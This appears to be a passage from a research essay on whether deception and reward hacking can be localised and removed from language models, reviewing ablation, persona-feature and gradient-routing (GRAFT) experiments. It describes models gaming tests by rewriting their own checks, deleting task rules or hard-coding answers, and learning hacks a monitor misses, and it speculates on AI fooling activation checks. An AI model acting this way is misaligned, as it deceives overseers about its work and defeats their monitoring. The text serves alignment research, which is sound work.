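Suppose the agent divides one unit of effort between honesty and finishing the task, so that $A + B = 1$. The best division is half each, and $U$ falls without limit as either $A$ or $B$ approaches zero. The agent would therefore never give up all of its honesty to finish the task.

Another commenter doubted that training would produce such an agent, because a task is a concrete goal, whereas "avoid deception" covers a large, irregular category of behaviour. Penalising examples of deception might only produce scattered reflexes, which the AI would later treat as obstacles. Byrnes agreed that penalties were a poor plan, partly because they also teach an AI not to get caught, but he saw no reason why failure was inevitable.

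A similar reply proposed a check on the AI's plans that also covers plans to get around the check, just as people who refuse to break a rule will usually also refuse to hire someone to break it. The objection was that the check would have to use the AI's full intelligence and keep up as the AI improved, so building it may be as hard as giving the AI any other desired goal.

Some readers thought other safeguards would catch the deception. Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, said most people who want honest AI would train it to report its reasoning faithfully, rather than only penalise deception. Soares answered that an AI may understand its reasoning and still not care about reporting it. Another reader suggested giving the finished plan back to the AI and checking its activations for signs that it recognised the plan as deceptive, regardless of how it had produced the plan. The reader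 admitted it would be hard to ensure the AI had not learned to fool this check.

These replies give reasons to think an AI could be honest, but they rely on adding a desire or a check rather than deleting a part. If they are right, developers might do better to map and protect whatever supports honesty than to search for a deception module.

### Deception after repeated ablation

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception directly, from DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million weights. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones. Kapelko trained sparse autoencoders on two of the model's feed-forward layers and scored each feature by

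$\text{score}(f) = \dfrac{\text{maximum activation on false statements}}{\text{mean activation on true statements} + \epsilon}$

In each cycle, Kapelko deleted up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, then fine-tuned the model for five passes on false statements alone. The score fell sharply after each deletion but recovered during fine-tuning, often to a higher level than before, and showed no lasting decline over ten cycles. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5, meaning the typical probability given to the correct token fell by about 27%. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed through the network and entangled with general language ability.

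The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The fine-tuning taught the model to produce false statements again, so their return doesn't show that the function had survived. Most of the damage to ordinary text also occurred during the fine-tuning. Without a control run that ablated random features, nobody can tell how much the deletions contributed to that damage. Kapelko acknowledges that this control is missing.

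The score is also flawed because it divides a maximum by a mean. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 on 1% of true statements and 1% of false ones, and 0 on the rest. Its score is about $10/0.1 = 100$. A second feature has an activation of 2 on every false statement and 0.1 on every true one, so its score is about $2/0.1 = 20$. The procedure would delete the first feature before the second, although only the second distinguishes true statements from false ones.

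Kapelko also defined deception as giving a false answer when the prompt asks for one, but a model that does this is following instructions and deceives nobody. The result is best read as another example of relearning in a small model. It gives little support to Soares's argument, which is about systems that can plan.

### Features for misaligned personas

Work on emergent misalignment gives more reason to think that something like a trait can have a compact internal cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features that could make a normal model misaligned. The most effective one activated strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters in the original training text. Among jailbreak prompts, it activated most on those that try to change which character the model is playing. The paper therefore calls it the "toxic persona" feature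 and interprets it as representing a character with consistent traits rather than any one trait.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

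These results show that one direction can control a broad range of bad behaviour, which is encouraging for the use of rough maps. But steering does not remove anything from the model, and the model may also need the same direction to write a convincing villain or recognise a manipulative message.

The contrast with *The Secret Agenda* suggests that removing a persona may not remove all deception. Persona features may control whether a model acts like a bad character, while an ordinary assistant can still lie in a game because lying helps it win. If so, removing a persona would leave the second kind of deception, which is the kind Soares described. Nobody has tested this explanation by suppressing persona features in such a game.

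### Letting misbehaviour form in a marked region

In 2025, researchers working on gradient routing returned to Ngo's idea of training misbehaviour into a model so that it can be removed. Their version would let a model learn to reward hack, confine what it learned to a chosen region, and then delete that region. If the region had acquired a general tendency to hack, deleting it might also prevent hacks that never occurred in training.

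Cloud and colleagues had already separated two goals in this way. Their agent had 273,000 weights and moved around a 5 × 5 grid. They routed what it learned from reaching different end points to different modules, without changing the reward. Ablating one module then steered the agent towards the other module's goal. The result suggests that developers can make one goal removable if they can label when the agent pursues it. It doesn't show that they can remove goal-seeking itself, since the agent still pursued the remaining goal.

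Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested the idea on language models. Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a trained model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor flags some of the model's hacks but always misses certain kinds.

| Attempt | Active adapters | Adapters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a hack | Both | Removable one, at double strength |
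| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Separate task where hacking is impossible | Kept one | Kept one |

Monitors are usually used to penalise whatever they flag, which can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. In one of Ward and colleagues' small experiments, the model earned 1 point for naming the colour of an object and 0.1 for each unnecessary word such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but missed "indeed". With a penalty of 10, "A banana is actually yellow" fell from 1.1 points to −8.9, while "A banana is indeed yellow" still earned 1.1, and the model learned to say "indeed" every time. GRAFT uses the monitor only to choose which weights to update, so both answers keep their 1.1 points and the model gains nothing by avoiding detection.

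### Reward hacking in an 8-billion-weight model

The main test used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic game. The model had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once, and return its solution and the program that tests it. It earned the reward if its solution passed its own version of the test. It could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number be used once, or by changing the problem. The monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

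| Training | Attempts that hacked |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged hacks | about 26% |
| Both adapters, without routing, one then deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model never used the hack that the monitor could detect. It deleted the rule instead, so a developer watching the monitor might have thought the model was honest. After GRAFT and the deletion of the adapter, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original model on a version of the game where cheating was impossible. The control without routing shows that deleting an adapter wasn't enough by itself.

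The experiment doesn't show that the removable adapter had absorbed the undetected hacks, because these hardly appeared during training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model was already earning the reward with the hack the monitor could detect, so it had little to gain from finding others. In some of their six small environments, undetected hacks occurred throughout training, and deleting the adapter still reduced them. The model in those environments had 135 million weights, and the researchers also applied a penalty during the steps that trained only the kept adapter.

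New tasks are a better test of whether the adapter held a general tendency. On a set of programming problems, the model with both adapters hacked 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the original model and 9.9% after deletion. It mostly did so by writing the expected answers directly into its code, which was impossible in the arithmetic game. This suggests that the adapter had learned something broader than one hack. But when Ward and colleagues changed the prompts more, the effect disappeared in four of five versions. The adapter then increased hacking by at most about two percentage points, and deleting it lowered performance by three to seven points.

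Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at longer programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained hacks, and only a fifth of those had labels. They then tested the models on 99 new tasks, using a prompt to instruct them to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, most methods led to cheating on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers trained only one model with each method, and note that ignoring an instruction to cheat may itself be undesirable.

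### When the trait forms outside the region

An unflagged hack updates both adapters, so the kept one can learn to hack too. This happened in a small environment based on addition, where the model could again earn extra points by using unnecessary words. When Ward and colleagues swapped which words the monitor caught and which it missed, the model still hacked about 60% of the time after they deleted the removable adapter. They explain that GRAFT fails if what the removable adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones. A developer who doesn't know about the undetected hacks can't measure in advance whether it will.

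The deletion may also remove useful skills, because unflagged honest attempts update both adapters. GRAFT often did worse than penalties on the intended task. It also can't help if the model hacks on every attempt, because there is no honest behaviour to reinforce. In one version of a sorting task, the model attempted the hack even where it earned nothing, and never learned to sort.

Deception could be harder to confine than these hacks. The original model may already tend to deceive, and GRAFT would leave that tendency in place because it freezes the original weights and deletes only what it adds. The monitor must also flag some examples during training. In Soares's story, the AI doesn't combine its methods to deceive until after training, so there is no flagged example to route. If a model did deceive during training and the monitor caught none of it, both adapters would learn from the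 successful lies.
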